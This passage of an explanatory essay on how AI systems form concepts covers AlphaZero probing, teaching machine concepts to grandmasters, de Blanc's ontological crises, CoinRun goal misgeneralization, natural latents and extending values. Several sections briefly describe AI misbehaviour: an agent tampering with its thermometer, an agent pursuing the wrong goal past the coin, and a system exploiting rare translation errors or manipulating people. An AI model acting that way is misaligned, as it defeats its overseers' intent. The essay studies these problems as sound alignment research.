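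An accurate probe also doesn't guarantee that the network has the same concept as the people who wrote the formula. In the preprint, McGrath and colleagues point out that a probe can't distinguish a concept from something that tends to occur with it. They also looked at the positions where the probe for Stockfish's score made its largest errors. In all 12 of those where the probe overrated White's position, Black's queen could be taken in the middle of an exchange. Stockfish's formula can ignore half-finished exchanges because Stockfish's search will play them out. AlphaZero's network apparently took them into account, so its closest match to Stockfish's concept of "who is better" was somewhat different.

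The match with human concepts can also get worse with more training. As AlphaZero got stronger, probes for threats became more accurate and then less accurate, and after about 100,000 training steps material was harder to read from the later layers. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar drop across the layers of another strong chess model with 270 million parameters. Its early layers encoded human concepts with up to 85% accuracy, and its deeper layers with only 50% to 65%. Lomasov and colleagues describe the deeper representations as alien. They may be, but a network could also use a familiar concept in its early layers and then discard it, or keep it in a form that a simple probe can't read.

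### Finding a concept that has no name

A probe needs a concept chosen in advance, so several of the same researchers used another method to look for concepts that AlphaZero has and people don't. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) defines a concept as a unit of knowledge, meaning that one agent can teach it to another, who can then use it to solve a new task. Like a probe, the method represents a concept by a list of weights *v* and measures how strongly a position shows it by *v · z*, where *z* is the network's activity.

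The researchers began with positions where two versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The versions were 75 Elo points apart, so the stronger one should score about 61% against the weaker. The difference between them is probably something AlphaZero learned late in training.

For each position, the search gives a line of play that AlphaZero chose and others that it considered worse. Schut and colleagues looked for a *v* that was higher along the chosen line at every step *t*:

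*v · z*ₜ(chosen) ≥ *v · z*ₜ(worse)

Many lists satisfy this, so Schut and colleagues took the one with the smallest total weight, which tends to use only a few of the network's numbers. Suppose the activity has three numbers, which are (3, 2, 2) and then (4, 1, 2) along the chosen line, and (1, 1, 3) and then (2, 2, 1) along the worse line. Only the first number is higher on the chosen line both times, so *v* = (1, 0, 0) satisfies the condition. In practice the activity has thousands of numbers, and far too many lists satisfy a single comparison. Schut and colleagues therefore added worse lines that branch off later in the chosen line. They also skipped pairs that the search rated about the same, and ran the comparison in reverse, since a good plan sometimes works by avoiding something.

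This produces many candidates, including some that players already know and others that apply to only one position. To find the teachable ones, Schut and colleagues used earlier versions of AlphaZero as students. For each candidate, they chose the latest version that agreed with the final one on fewer than 20% of the positions that exemplified the concept. The student trained on some of these positions and took a test on the rest. It improved much more than a student trained on ordinary positions from AlphaZero's games, and it sometimes learned in 50 passes through a small set of examples what would have taken up to 250,000 steps of self-play. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.

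They then checked the rest for novelty. They recorded the network's activity during AlphaZero's games and during grandmasters' games, found the main directions in each set, and tried to rebuild *v* from a limited number of them:

novelty = (error using grandmasters' games) − (error using AlphaZero's games)

A candidate passed if this was positive for every number of directions they used. Another 27.1% failed, so fewer than 2 in 100 of the original candidates passed both filters.

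The novelty score measures what appears in games, which isn't quite the same as what players know. A grandmaster might understand an idea but rarely get to play it, because other grandmasters anticipate and prevent it. The filters also favoured concepts that were easy to teach to another network, so the concepts that passed are weak evidence of how learnable AlphaZero's concepts are in general.

### Four world champions

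Schut and colleagues tested the surviving concepts on four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each player worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept at each of three stages. First the players tried to find the best move in each puzzle. Then they studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's preferred lines. Finally they tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Only the first and last stages were scored, and an answer was correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. Nobody told the players which concept a puzzle belonged to or described the concepts in words.

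| Grandmaster | Solved before study | Solved after study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

(The published table gives the last score as 7 out of 15, but the listed gain of 6 percentage points fits 7 out of 16.) Together the players went from 13 correct answers to 24 after seeing only four worked examples of each concept, which is a large improvement for people who were already among the best in the world.

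The experiment is also very small. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, and call the result statistically significant. That standard error looks too small. If the changes are whole numbers that match these counts and total 11, their standard error across concepts can't be much below 0.3. The gain would still be hard to explain by luck alone, but it is much less certain than reported.

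A more serious problem is that no comparison group took both tests without studying AlphaZero's lines. Schut and colleagues divided the puzzles between the tests at random, but with four per concept, one test could easily be harder than the other. The players may also have learned something more general, such as that the right answer in this experiment is usually a strange-looking move. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this, but think world champions are less susceptible to it than other players because they look for unusual ideas anyway. That's plausible, though one player scored 0 out of 12 on the first test. It would help to have players study one concept and then test them on another. If their scores rose just as much, they probably hadn't learned the particular concept.

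One of the concepts shows how hard it is to say what a player has learned. In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved his bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero moved it to g5, let a black pawn chase it away, and then put it on e3. The pawn's advance weakens the cover around Black's king, which lets White sacrifice the queen a few moves later. In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero made a quiet queen move that prepared a pawn sacrifice in front of its own king. The player solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before studying it, and two of four afterwards.

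Strong players know about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing material, but the combination surprised the grandmaster, who called it "not natural". Schut and colleagues admit that it isn't clear what the two examples have in common. They suspect that people learn which ideas belong in which positions, and that AlphaZero never picked up those habits. If so, the players may have gained a new concept or become willing to use old concepts in positions where they would normally have ruled them out, and either change would raise their scores.

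### New words for machine concepts

Such a concept would be easier to discuss if it had a name. Schut and colleagues note that any description in ordinary language will resemble concepts people already have, because the words already stand for those concepts. A really new concept might need a new term.

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) generalize this idea in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*. They assume that people and machines have different concepts, and treat understanding a model as a communication problem. They propose that people coin words for precise human concepts they want to teach machines, and for machine concepts they need to learn. A useful word must be general enough to apply in many situations but specific enough to convey something. In chess, "good move" would be too broad, and a word for one arrangement of the pieces would be too narrow.

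A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before the first layer. Researchers can therefore add a new word with its own embedding and train it until the word has the effect they want in a prompt. As a proof of concept, Hewitt and colleagues made one word that controls the length of a model's answers and another that makes repeated answers more varied.

*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025) reports further experiments with such words. In one, the researchers tried to control up to three properties of an answer at once, labelled "short", "numerical" and "likely". The new words succeeded more often than a prompt with a few examples and were particularly effective for "likely", the most complex of the three, and for combinations that included it.

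The researchers also asked models what the new words meant. They trained one word to produce incorrect answers, starting from the embedding of the ordinary word "single". They then asked the model a set of questions, such as what kinds of responses the word described, and had a Gemini model summarise the replies. The summary correctly linked the word to incorrect answers. Not every question worked for every word, so a single reply may reveal much less than the whole set.

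This is encouraging because the model could describe in English something it had learned only as a list of numbers. But the researchers could tell that the description was right because they already had the concept of an incorrect answer. If only the model had the concept, they would have nothing to check the description against. If the model behaved the same way when the description replaced the word, the description would have captured the word's effect on the model, but a person might still read it without understanding the concept.

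Length, variety and incorrectness are all human concepts, so these experiments mostly show that people can teach a model a new word for something they already understand. The chess study went in the harder direction, from machine to human, using examples without words. Adding a name to the examples seems worth trying, though the name probably wouldn't help much on its own. Players could get the same puzzles grouped under an invented name, and researchers could test whether it helped them recognise the idea in new positions or explain it to other players.

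### The Navier–Stokes proof

On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its unreleased models had solved a problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. For roughly 90 years, nobody had known whether a smooth three-dimensional flow could develop a singularity, a point where the smooth description fails, after a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that some flows do. The result is about the equations, and mathematicians and physicists don't expect real water to behave this way.

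OpenAI's researchers helped the model by passing key ideas between large teams of AI agents, and the work took 88 hours, as Metz reported in *OpenAI says its AI model has cracked one of Millennium math problems* (2026). According to The Free Press Journal's *What Is The Navier-Stokes Problem*, it involved roughly 10,000 agents and cost millions of dollars.

Most of the public dispute is about credit and prize eligibility, rather than whether the proof is correct. Independent researchers have accused OpenAI of building on their unpublished ideas. People also disagree about whether the result qualifies for the Clay Mathematics Institute's $1 million prize. The Free Press Journal reports that the proof covers a version of the equations with an external force pushing on the fluid, and that the prize specifies the version without one. The official problem description, which Charles Fefferman wrote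 for the institute, may weaken that objection, because its statements about breakdown allow an external force that is smooth and meets some other conditions. Someone still has to confirm that the force in the proof meets them.

OpenAI published a write-up and a version of the proof in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the definitions and axioms. So if the formal proof passes and adds no assumptions of its own, readers don't have to worry about a gap in the written proof.

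But Lean can only check the theorem that somebody typed in. People have to decide whether that theorem is the one they care about, and they can get small details wrong. In Lean's main mathematics library, for example, 1/0 equals 0, so a careless formal statement can be true when the ordinary statement is meaningless. The check also doesn't show that the write-up gives the same argument as the formal proof. Still, reading a theorem and its definitions is usually much less work than reading a proof of this length.

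### A hard text need not contain a new concept

Two weeks after the announcement, mathematicians believed the proof was technically correct but had learned very little from it. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), Fields Medalist James Maynard of Oxford says it has been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the proof. The AI-drafted manuscript is dense and 166 pages long, and Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who uses AI in his own research, complains that it "is not written for humans".

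The model may have found concepts that people don't have, but these complaints aren't evidence that it did. A proof can be hard to read because it leaves out the motivation, gives a hundred minor steps the same emphasis as the important one, or goes through a long calculation with standard tools. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map by having a computer check more than a thousand cases. Nobody could take in the whole proof at once, even though the computer hadn't formed a new concept.

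Gómez-Serrano thinks that the Navier–Stokes proof could help the field after serious rewriting. If he is right, at least part of the proof's difficulty comes from how it is written. A rewrite would also be a good test of whether the proof contains new concepts. If mathematicians can turn it into 40 clear pages using only familiar ideas, it probably contained none. If they keep having to define an unfamiliar object to make the argument manageable, and that object also helps with other problems, that would be fairly good evidence of a new concept. Even then, the mathematicians might have invented the concept while rewriting the proof.

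Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles, worries instead about losing the effort of solving a problem, which he told Metz is often what teaches mathematicians something. He compared AI to a machine that lifts the weights for you at the gym. On this view, even a well-written proof might teach mathematicians less than finding it themselves would have. This matters here because people wanted more than the answer. Knowing that a flow can break down doesn't provide a new toolkit for complicated flows, but Tristan Buckmaster of New York University expects that a deeper understanding of the equations would, and that this could lead to better models of turbulence.

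The world champions had an easier time partly because the material was prepared for them, while the mathematicians got a manuscript. Schut and colleagues threw out nearly all the candidate concepts, picked chess positions that exemplified the rest, and gave the players new puzzles to try. NPR reports that OpenAI has since set up an independent advisory group to help review and circulate new results, which might lead to material that is easier to learn from.

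### Checking a claim without learning its concepts

People can often check a machine's result without learning the concepts behind it, if the result is stated in terms they already understand. For example, mathematicians understood the claim "some smooth flows break down in finite time" long before anyone could prove it, and Lean can check the proof even if nobody finds it illuminating.

This would work even if the proof did contain new concepts. A formal proof has to define every new term using earlier ones, all the way down to the axioms. Lean can check the definitions even if no one sees why they are useful. A concept inside a neural network comes with no such definition. Schut and colleagues could write down the weights for AlphaZero's concepts, but those weights don't define the concepts in terms of bishops and pawns.

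Chess is similar, though the check is less conclusive. If the reason given for AlphaZero's bishop detour is that it improves White's chances, other strong programs can play the position out many times from both sides, and anyone can count the wins. But if the only reason given is that the move increases the quantity measured by *v*, a player who hasn't learned the concept could recompute the number and still not know whether to care about it.

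Suppose a system on a fishing boat sorts the catch by a concept of its own, which the crew call "Q". If it reports that there are no whales in the net, the crew can check by looking, however the system reached its conclusion. But to check a report that there is no Q in the net, they would have to learn what Q is or trust something else that detects it.

To check a claim, people need a way to test it as well as words they understand. "This plan won't harm anyone" uses only ordinary words, but nobody can state it in Lean, and waiting to see what happens may be too dangerous. Debate is meant to help with informal claims like this.

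## Goals written in terms that later learning replaces

Suppose engineers build an agent to keep a room at a steady temperature. The agent models the world with classical physics, so the engineers define temperature by the movement of atoms. Then the agent learns quantum mechanics, in which atoms aren't clearly defined objects and may not appear among the basic entities. It now predicts the room's behavior better, but its goal refers to something its new model doesn't contain.

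In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), Peter de Blanc used the term "ontological crisis" for what happens when an agent's goal is defined in terms of a model of the world that the agent later replaces. One way to avoid the crisis is to define the goal by the agent's inputs, such as a thermometer reading, because the inputs stay the same whatever the agent learns. De Blanc found this unsatisfactory because the reading is only a proxy for the room's temperature, which is what engineers care about, and an agent whose goal is the reading may tamper with the thermometer. He wanted the agent to keep a goal about the world and translate it whenever its model of the world changed.

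### A corridor with an extra square

De Blanc's method works on small models with a finite list of hidden states. For each action, a table *T* gives the probability of moving from each state to each other state. Another table, *A*, gives the probability of what the agent will see in each state. The old model has tables *T*₀ and *A*₀, and the new one has *T*₁ and *A*₁. The agent needs a map φ that matches each state of the new model with a state of the old one, or with a probability for each of several. A new state *s* is then worth the average of the old utilities *U*₀ over the old states *r* that it maps to:

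*U*₁(*s*) = Σ φ(*r* | *s*) · *U*₀(*r*)

To choose φ, de Blanc added a second map, ψ, from the old model to the new. If the two maps are good, either model can stand in for the other. The agent can start from a new state, translate it with φ, let the old model predict the result of an action, and translate the prediction back with ψ. The answer should be close to what the new model predicts directly. De Blanc measured the mismatch by KL divergence, *D*, and looked for the pair of maps that made the total as small as possible:

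Σ [*D*(*T*₁ ‖ ψ*T*₀φ) + *D*(*T*₀ ‖ φ*T*₁ψ)] + *D*(*A*₁ ‖ *A*₀φ) + *D*(*A*₀ ‖ *A*₁ψ)

The sum runs over the agent's actions, and the last two terms check that the models agree about what the agent will see.

In his example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it discovers the corridor has five squares. The table shows the best map that de Blanc's program found. The third column gives each square's translated value for the agent's actual goal. The last column does the same for a goal de Blanc didn't consider, standing in the second square from the left.

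| New square | Matching old square | Value if the goal was old square 4 | Value if the goal was old square 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally | 0 | 0.503 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

For the actual goal, the agent should stand at the right end of the longer corridor, as most people would expect. For the other goal, the middle square is worth half as much as the second one, and it isn't clear that anybody would want that. If the programmers chose the second square because it has a heater in it, the middle square should be worth nothing. If they only wanted the agent to keep away from the doors at both ends, squares 2, 3 and 4 should be equally good. The right translation depends on the programmers' reason, which the method has no access to.

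The match between the models is also fairly rough. An agent that moves right from the middle square of the new model should end up in new square 4. But φ puts the agent in old square 2 or 3, and one step right takes it to old square 3 or 4. ψ then translates the result into new square 4 with a probability of only 36% and new square 5 with a probability of about 50%. Some error of this kind is unavoidable, because four squares can't behave exactly like five.

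De Blanc's program started from random maps and improved them step by step, and different starts led to different local optima. He reported the best of 10 runs. More runs could help find a better map, but they would not help choose between maps that fit equally well. Suppose the agent could only stay put or step in a random direction, and could see that it was at an end but not which end. A map that reversed the corridor would then fit exactly as well as the one in the table, and nothing the agent observed would be evidence against it, but it would send the agent to the left end.

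De Blanc called his method ad hoc and said it wasn't practical for large ontologies. It also needs both models as explicit tables, which nobody has for a neural network. He ended by suggesting that programmers could give utilities for only some of the states in a single model and the agent would have to generalise to the rest, which is closer to how people train neural networks.

### Learning two goals and asking which is right

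Stuart Armstrong of the company Aligned AI uses the term "model splintering" for cases where the world, or a learner's model of it, changes so much that old definitions stop working. *Concept Extrapolation* (2023), a primer he co-wrote, is named after the remedy, which is to extend the old concept to the new situation. The primer treats retraining during deployment as essential, so this approach is the opposite of locking the ontology.

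The learner looks for several concepts that fit all its past data but disagree about new cases. It then either takes an action that is acceptable under all of them or asks a person to choose between them. Armstrong's group tested this idea on CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs from left to right past monsters and lava to reach a coin.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) trained an agent on levels of this game where the coin was always at the right end, so "get the coin" and "go to the right end" earned the same reward. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level, still dodging obstacles competently. In *CoinRun* (2023), Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues trained a standard agent in the same way on 100,000 levels. Their own agent used a proprietary method called ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation). It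 explored 50 levels with the coin in random places, without receiving any reward, and compared what it saw with the rewarded and unrewarded situations from its training. It produced two candidate rewards, corresponding to reaching the right end and getting the coin.

One version of the agent, called "prudent", pursued the average of the two rewards. For the other version, a person looked at one typical picture for each candidate reward and picked the reward whose picture showed the coin. The agent then practised on the new levels, using its own estimate of the chosen reward. Armstrong and colleagues tested everything on 50,000 further levels, along with a baseline that moved and jumped to the right at random.

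| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Random moves to the right | 55.5% |
| Standard agent | 59.1% |
| Prudent ACE agent | 65.4% |
| ACE agent after one human choice | 71.7% |

Armstrong and colleagues describe this as a more than fourfold improvement because they count only what each agent adds to the baseline (16.2 percentage points against 3.6). The ACE agent also turned back for coins that the standard agent ignored, though it still missed the coin more than a quarter of the time. Unlike the standard agent, it practised on levels of the new kind, so some of the gain may come from handling those levels better.

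Developers who foresee the ambiguity can fix it much more simply by varying the training levels a little. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level learned to find them anywhere. A method like ACE is more useful for ambiguities that nobody foresaw. CoinRun can't test how well such a method would find those, because everyone involved already knew the two candidate goals.

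Tests on images cover more kinds of ambiguity. In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Lee et al. trained a network to produce several classifications, all accurate on the labelled pictures but as different as possible on unlabelled ones. They then used a few extra labels to choose which one to keep. In one set of experiments with photographs of celebrities' faces, two attributes always went together in the labelled pictures, so the pictures didn't show which one the label referred to. The method beat earlier ones in all but one setting. *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) also concentrates on correlations without exceptions, where the right generalisation is "fundamentally underspecified".

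Choosing between the candidates can be cheap. Lee et al. calculate that *m* randomly chosen labels are enough to pick the best of *N* candidates with probability at least 1 − δ, where Δ is the gap in error rate between the best candidate and the runner-up:

*m* = 2(log 2*N* − log δ) / Δ²

Choosing between two candidates with a 5% chance of error takes about 35 labels if the gap between them is 50 percentage points, and almost 900 if it is 10. The CoinRun agent needed only one answer because it showed the person pictures that distinguished its two candidates. Adding more candidates hardly increases the number of labels needed, which is an argument for generating many.

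Methods that generate several candidate concepts work only if the candidates include the right one. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* found that these methods depend heavily on the learning algorithm, and that using the second-best one could lower accuracy by up to 20 percentage points on standard image datasets. Generating more candidates didn't solve this. Two concepts can disagree about new images in endless ways, most of which have nothing to do with what anyone meant.

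Averaging the candidate goals can also be risky. Suppose one plan scores 10 under the first goal and −4 under the second, while another plan scores 2 under both. The first plan has the higher average, at 3 against 2, but does serious damage if the second goal is the right one. An agent that judged each plan by its worst score would choose the other plan. The drawback of this rule is that, with enough candidate goals, almost any plan scores badly under at least one.

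A more basic problem with asking is that the person may not have an answer. The people who built CoinRun's reward always meant it to be for reaching the coin, so they could have said so. But when a learner splits "fish" into two categories, its developers may never have decided which of them the rule should cover.

### A chicken described as a small, pale fellow

Armstrong has since turned concept extrapolation into a broader research programme, which he calls value generalisation. Like Yudkowsky, he thinks the world corrects factual concepts but not values. A machine might stop using the concept "human" and track atoms instead, without its predictions getting worse. But if it has a goal about humans, something must still fill the concept's role in that goal, whether or not it helps with prediction.

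In Armstrong's account, people extend a concept by noticing that a situation doesn't fit it, picking out the features that matter, and weighing them. He thinks language models are good at the weighing but depend on someone else's description for the first two steps. To test this, he adapted the story of Diogenes, who is supposed to have answered Plato's definition of a human as a featherless biped by holding up a plucked chicken. Armstrong told a Claude model that Diogenes was gripping a small, pale fellow by the neck and arguing that the fellow was too stupid to be human. The model concluded that the fellow was clearly human and didn't mention that he might be a chicken.

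This is only one test, and a person with only the description might have made the same mistake. A commenter pointed out that anyone who saw the real chicken would have had far more information than the description gives. Armstrong has kept some details of his plan private, so it is hard to say whether it would do better. He also admits that the research is risky, because he doubts that anyone can make a system good at extending values without also making it better at extending every other concept.

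### Quantities that different learners can translate

A goal would need much less of this help if its terms were the same in every good model of the world. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves that under certain conditions they are. A latent is something a learner doesn't observe directly but uses to explain what it does observe, as a doctor uses an infection to explain a fever and a cough. In the paper, two learners, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two observations, *X*₁ and *X*₂, but may explain them with different latents. Alice doesn't know which latent Bob uses, but she wants a guarantee that it will determine hers.

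Her latent, Λ, has to meet two conditions. Mediation requires that Λ account for the whole connection between the observations, so that someone who knows Λ learns nothing more about *X*₂ from *X*₁:

*P*(*X*₁, *X*₂ | Λ) = *P*(*X*₁ | Λ) · *P*(*X*₂ | Λ)

Redundancy requires that each observation be enough to work out Λ without the other:

Λ = *f*₁(*X*₁) = *f*₂(*X*₂)

Wentworth and Lorell call a latent natural if it meets both conditions. Their standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium in a container. Anyone can estimate the temperature accurately from any one region, and once they know it, the positions of the molecules in one region give almost no information about those in a distant one.

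The guarantee has a short proof. Bob uses his latent to explain why the observations are related, so it must mediate as well, which means that *X*₁ and *X*₂ are independent given his latent. But anyone can compute Alice's latent from either *X*₁ or *X*₂ alone, so given Bob's latent, hers must be independent of itself. This is possible only if hers has a single fixed value once Bob's is known, so Bob's latent determines Alice's.

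Alice can't get the guarantee from any weaker conditions. Bob could use *X*₁ itself as his latent, because *X*₁ trivially accounts for its own connection with *X*₂, or he could use *X*₂. Alice's latent therefore has to follow from either of them, which is the redundancy condition. If Alice and Bob both use natural latents for the same observations, each latent determines the other.

Wentworth and Lorell work through a case with coins. Carol has a coin that may be biased, and she starts out considering every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips it in two batches of 1,000 and notes whether heads or tails was more common in each. The bias mediates between the two batches. The majority is nearly redundant, because the batches have the same majority unless the coin is very close to fair. They disagree about 2% of the time.

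Wentworth and Lorell measure "nearly" using entropy, which is 1 bit for a fair coin toss. Someone who has seen one batch has, on average, 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the other. The theorem guarantees that someone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority. So if one learner thinks in terms of "mostly heads" and another in terms of biases, the second can almost always work out what the first means. The first can't work out which bias the second means, because "mostly heads" fits a bias of 60% as well as one of 90%.

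The bias itself is closer to being natural. Each batch usually estimates it to within two or three percentage points, though no batch can determine it to ten decimal places. A learner could round the bias to make it easier to recover from each batch, but rounding also discards a little of the information that connects the batches, so it improves redundancy but weakens mediation.

This result may resolve de Blanc's original crisis. If the classical and quantum models make the same predictions about separate regions of the room, and temperature is a natural latent over those regions, the latents in the quantum model determine the temperature even if none of them refers to atoms. The engineers' mistake was to write the goal in terms of atoms when they cared about temperature. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists could use the same idea to check whether a concept is likely to survive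 the next theory.

### Concepts that fail the conditions

Many pairs of observations have no natural latent. For one to exist exactly, the two observations must always agree on some quantity that accounts for everything they have in common. Two sisters' heights, for example, are correlated because the sisters share parents and a childhood. But nobody can work out those shared causes from one sister's height, and whatever someone can work out exactly from either height won't explain the correlation.

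Some of the concepts that people most want in a goal seem more like the heights than like temperature. A surgeon performs the same operation whether or not the patient agreed to it, so a learner that sees only the operation can't tell whether the patient consented. Other evidence may exist, such as a signed form or what the patient says afterwards. But dishonest people try to remove or fake such evidence, and goals about consent and honesty matter most when someone is being dishonest.

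The guarantee also assumes that the two learners make the same predictions about the observations in question. A learner often forms a new concept because it predicts something better than the old one did. Where the learner's predictions differ from people's, the theorem no longer guarantees a translation. The two learners must also divide the observations into *X*₁ and *X*₂ in the same way, and Bob's latent must explain the whole connection between *X*₁ and *X*₂.

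Approximation causes a further problem for safety because entropy, like the averaged KL divergence, can be small even when there are large errors in rare cases. A bound of 0.12 bits would allow a translation that is no better than a coin toss in 12% of cases, and a powerful system might seek those cases out. The bound also gets looser as the number of separate observations grows, so Wentworth and Lorell recommend grouping the observations into two large batches.

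Even when a translation is guaranteed to exist, it is a mathematical function that somebody still has to find. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that learners would have to do the hard work of finding out which words refer to which natural latents.

### Whether separately trained networks converge

Wentworth and Lorell expect many learners to settle on natural latents without being told to. A natural latent contains only the information needed to predict one of two observations from the other, so a learner with limited capacity will tend to keep it. A learner that can't rely on any single input also has a reason to use it, because either observation alone is enough to recover it.

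Wentworth and Lorell cite some evidence that networks converge in practice. In 2024, Huh and colleagues compared which items different networks treat as similar, and found that networks trained on images and those trained on text agreed more as they became more capable. Huh and colleagues reported that agreement between the two kinds was still low, at about 0.16 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and they left open how much of the gap was noise. Wentworth and Lorell also mention that developers can often merge several models into one. That is weaker evidence, because the merged models usually began as copies of the same pretrained network and may simply have kept the concepts they started with.

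The evidence from chess is mixed on whether networks learn the concepts people use. AlphaZero formed many human concepts without seeing human games, but some of them became harder to read from its network as it got stronger. Even if strong networks converge with one another, they may not converge with people, since two chess programs could share a concept that no grandmaster has.

The way children learn words gives some reason for optimism. Children can learn a new word from a handful of examples, and Wentworth and Lorell infer that children must already have picked out most of the things a word might refer to. If networks divide up the world in much the same way, a few examples might be enough for them to learn human concepts too.

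### What the ants would have wanted

Even when a concept can be translated into a new model, the translation can't settle cases that the concept never covered. Vincent Conitzer explores an extreme version of this problem in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, a series of fictional memoirs. He imagines what would have happened if ants had somehow aligned humans with the ants' interests, as the ants understood them.

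In the first, people devote themselves to tasks that ants can grasp. They build bridges for the colonies and spear anteaters, but they never develop a theory of disease, so they don't know what to do when ants begin to die in large numbers. In the second, people are freer to act but get their satisfaction from killing anteaters. They cover much of the land with anteater farms so that they can release anteaters next to the colonies and kill them. The ants couldn't have foreseen this, and nobody could explain it to them afterwards.

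One remedy is to restrict what people may do. If they can only give the ants information, they can report where food is but can't explain a fungus. If they can only take actions that an ant would recognise, they can steer infected ants away from the colony but can't use an antifungal. Many colonies collapse under either restriction. In another memoir, people may do anything except alter the ant hill, which is sacred. They spread through the galaxy to protect the ants, who stay on Earth and never learn what a planet is.

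The last memoir comes closest to concept extrapolation. A Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences tries to work out what ants would want if they understood what people understand. It decides that certain ants would like to travel at close to the speed of light. Conitzer doubts that the question has an answer, because an ant that could understand such travel would be a very different creature. He argues that if the Council instead maximised the ants' pleasure minus their pain, it would mostly be following its own view of what is good for ants.

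Conitzer accepts that many researchers have more modest systems in mind. He is sceptical that people could understand everything important a machine could tell them, even with enough time and help, and points out that a century of quantum physics has brought little progress towards an intuitive understanding of it. But physicists without that intuition still use the theory to predict the results of experiments and design lasers. People can often make sensible decisions about things they only partly understand, so a human overseer would have much more to contribute than an ant.

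Conitzer thinks the answer depends partly on whether moral realism is true, that is, whether there are facts about right and wrong regardless of what anyone believes. If there are, a superintelligent system might discover them itself, although people might not like what it found. Otherwise, there may be no facts about how to extend a human value to new concepts, and the system would have to extend it the way people would.

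### Extending a concept the way people would

In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (January 2026), Joe Carlsmith describes much of philosophy as a way of deciding how concepts apply to unfamiliar cases. Carlsmith works on the values of Anthropic's Claude models but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. A philosopher proposes a principle, tests it against intuitions about particular cases, and revises either the principle or the intuitions, depending on which seem less secure. For example, people's existing moral practices may not contain a single correct answer to whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments, but people may still care a great deal about how they arrive at an answer.

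Carlsmith extends this beyond ethics. He thinks there may be no true answer about whether a concept still applies after scientific ontology changes, because that may depend partly on whether people are inclined to keep using it. On this view, the best translation for the middle square in de Blanc's corridor is the one the agent's programmers would endorse after thinking about it, since there is no right answer to discover.

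He splits the problem into capability and disposition. Advanced systems will probably be able to work out how people would extend a concept. It is harder to make sure that they extend it that way rather than in some way of their own. Reflection can also change a system's values. A system that starts out committed to honesty might decide that other things outweigh it, or might revise its values to make them simpler and more consistent (value systematization).

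Yudkowsky has argued that people couldn't even build a machine that maximises paperclips, because it would seek out objects that it counts as paperclips but people don't. Carlsmith replies that a concept only has to withstand the pressure that a particular system will put on it. A system that avoids dishonesty while doing something else puts less pressure on "honest" than one that tries to be as honest as possible. Unclear cases also often matter less. Someone who values life, for example, needn't worry much about whether a self-copying pattern in a computer simulation is alive.

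"Manipulation" is his main example of a concept that people need to get right. Brainwashing is clearly manipulation, but nobody has a good account of when emotional rhetoric counts as manipulation. An AI system that can predict how people will react to whatever it says will face such questions constantly. Armstrong's agent could resolve its uncertainty by showing a person two pictures, but asking a person about manipulation may not help, because the situation may be too complicated to explain or there may not be time. The system may also know that one wording of the question will get a "yes" and another will get a "no", so it can't ask without already deciding what counts as manipulation.

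Carlsmith would leave most difficult concepts until later. Developers could first build systems that don't go rogue, since lying about one's motives or killing people is wrong on any reasonable reading, and then use those systems to help with the subtler questions. He proposes training them on good examples of people extending a concept in practice, and studying how the systems generalise. One commenter on the essay doubts that this will work, because human judgements may become unreliable when a much more capable system is optimising against them. The commenter also asks whose philosophy developers should teach, given how much people disagree. Teaching one tradition would impose it on everyone else, while teaching all of them would mean teaching many that must be mistaken.

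Carlsmith worries that researchers can't wait for advanced systems to help them work out what manipulation is, because those systems would already be able to influence what the researchers conclude.

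## Reward models when the policy forms new concepts

Asking a person about every unclear case would make training too slow, so developers use a reward model instead. But the reward model has its own concepts, which don't automatically change when the policy's concepts do.

### From comparisons to a score

Most later work follows the method in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which was used to train simulated robots and Atari players. People watched pairs of one- or two-second clips of the agent's behaviour and picked the better clip in each pair. The researchers asked for comparisons because people compared clips much more consistently than they scored them.

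The reward model gives each clip a score, *r*. The Bradley–Terry formula turns two scores into a prediction about which clip a person will prefer:

*P*(A preferred to B) = e^*r*(A) / (e^*r*(A) + e^*r*(B))

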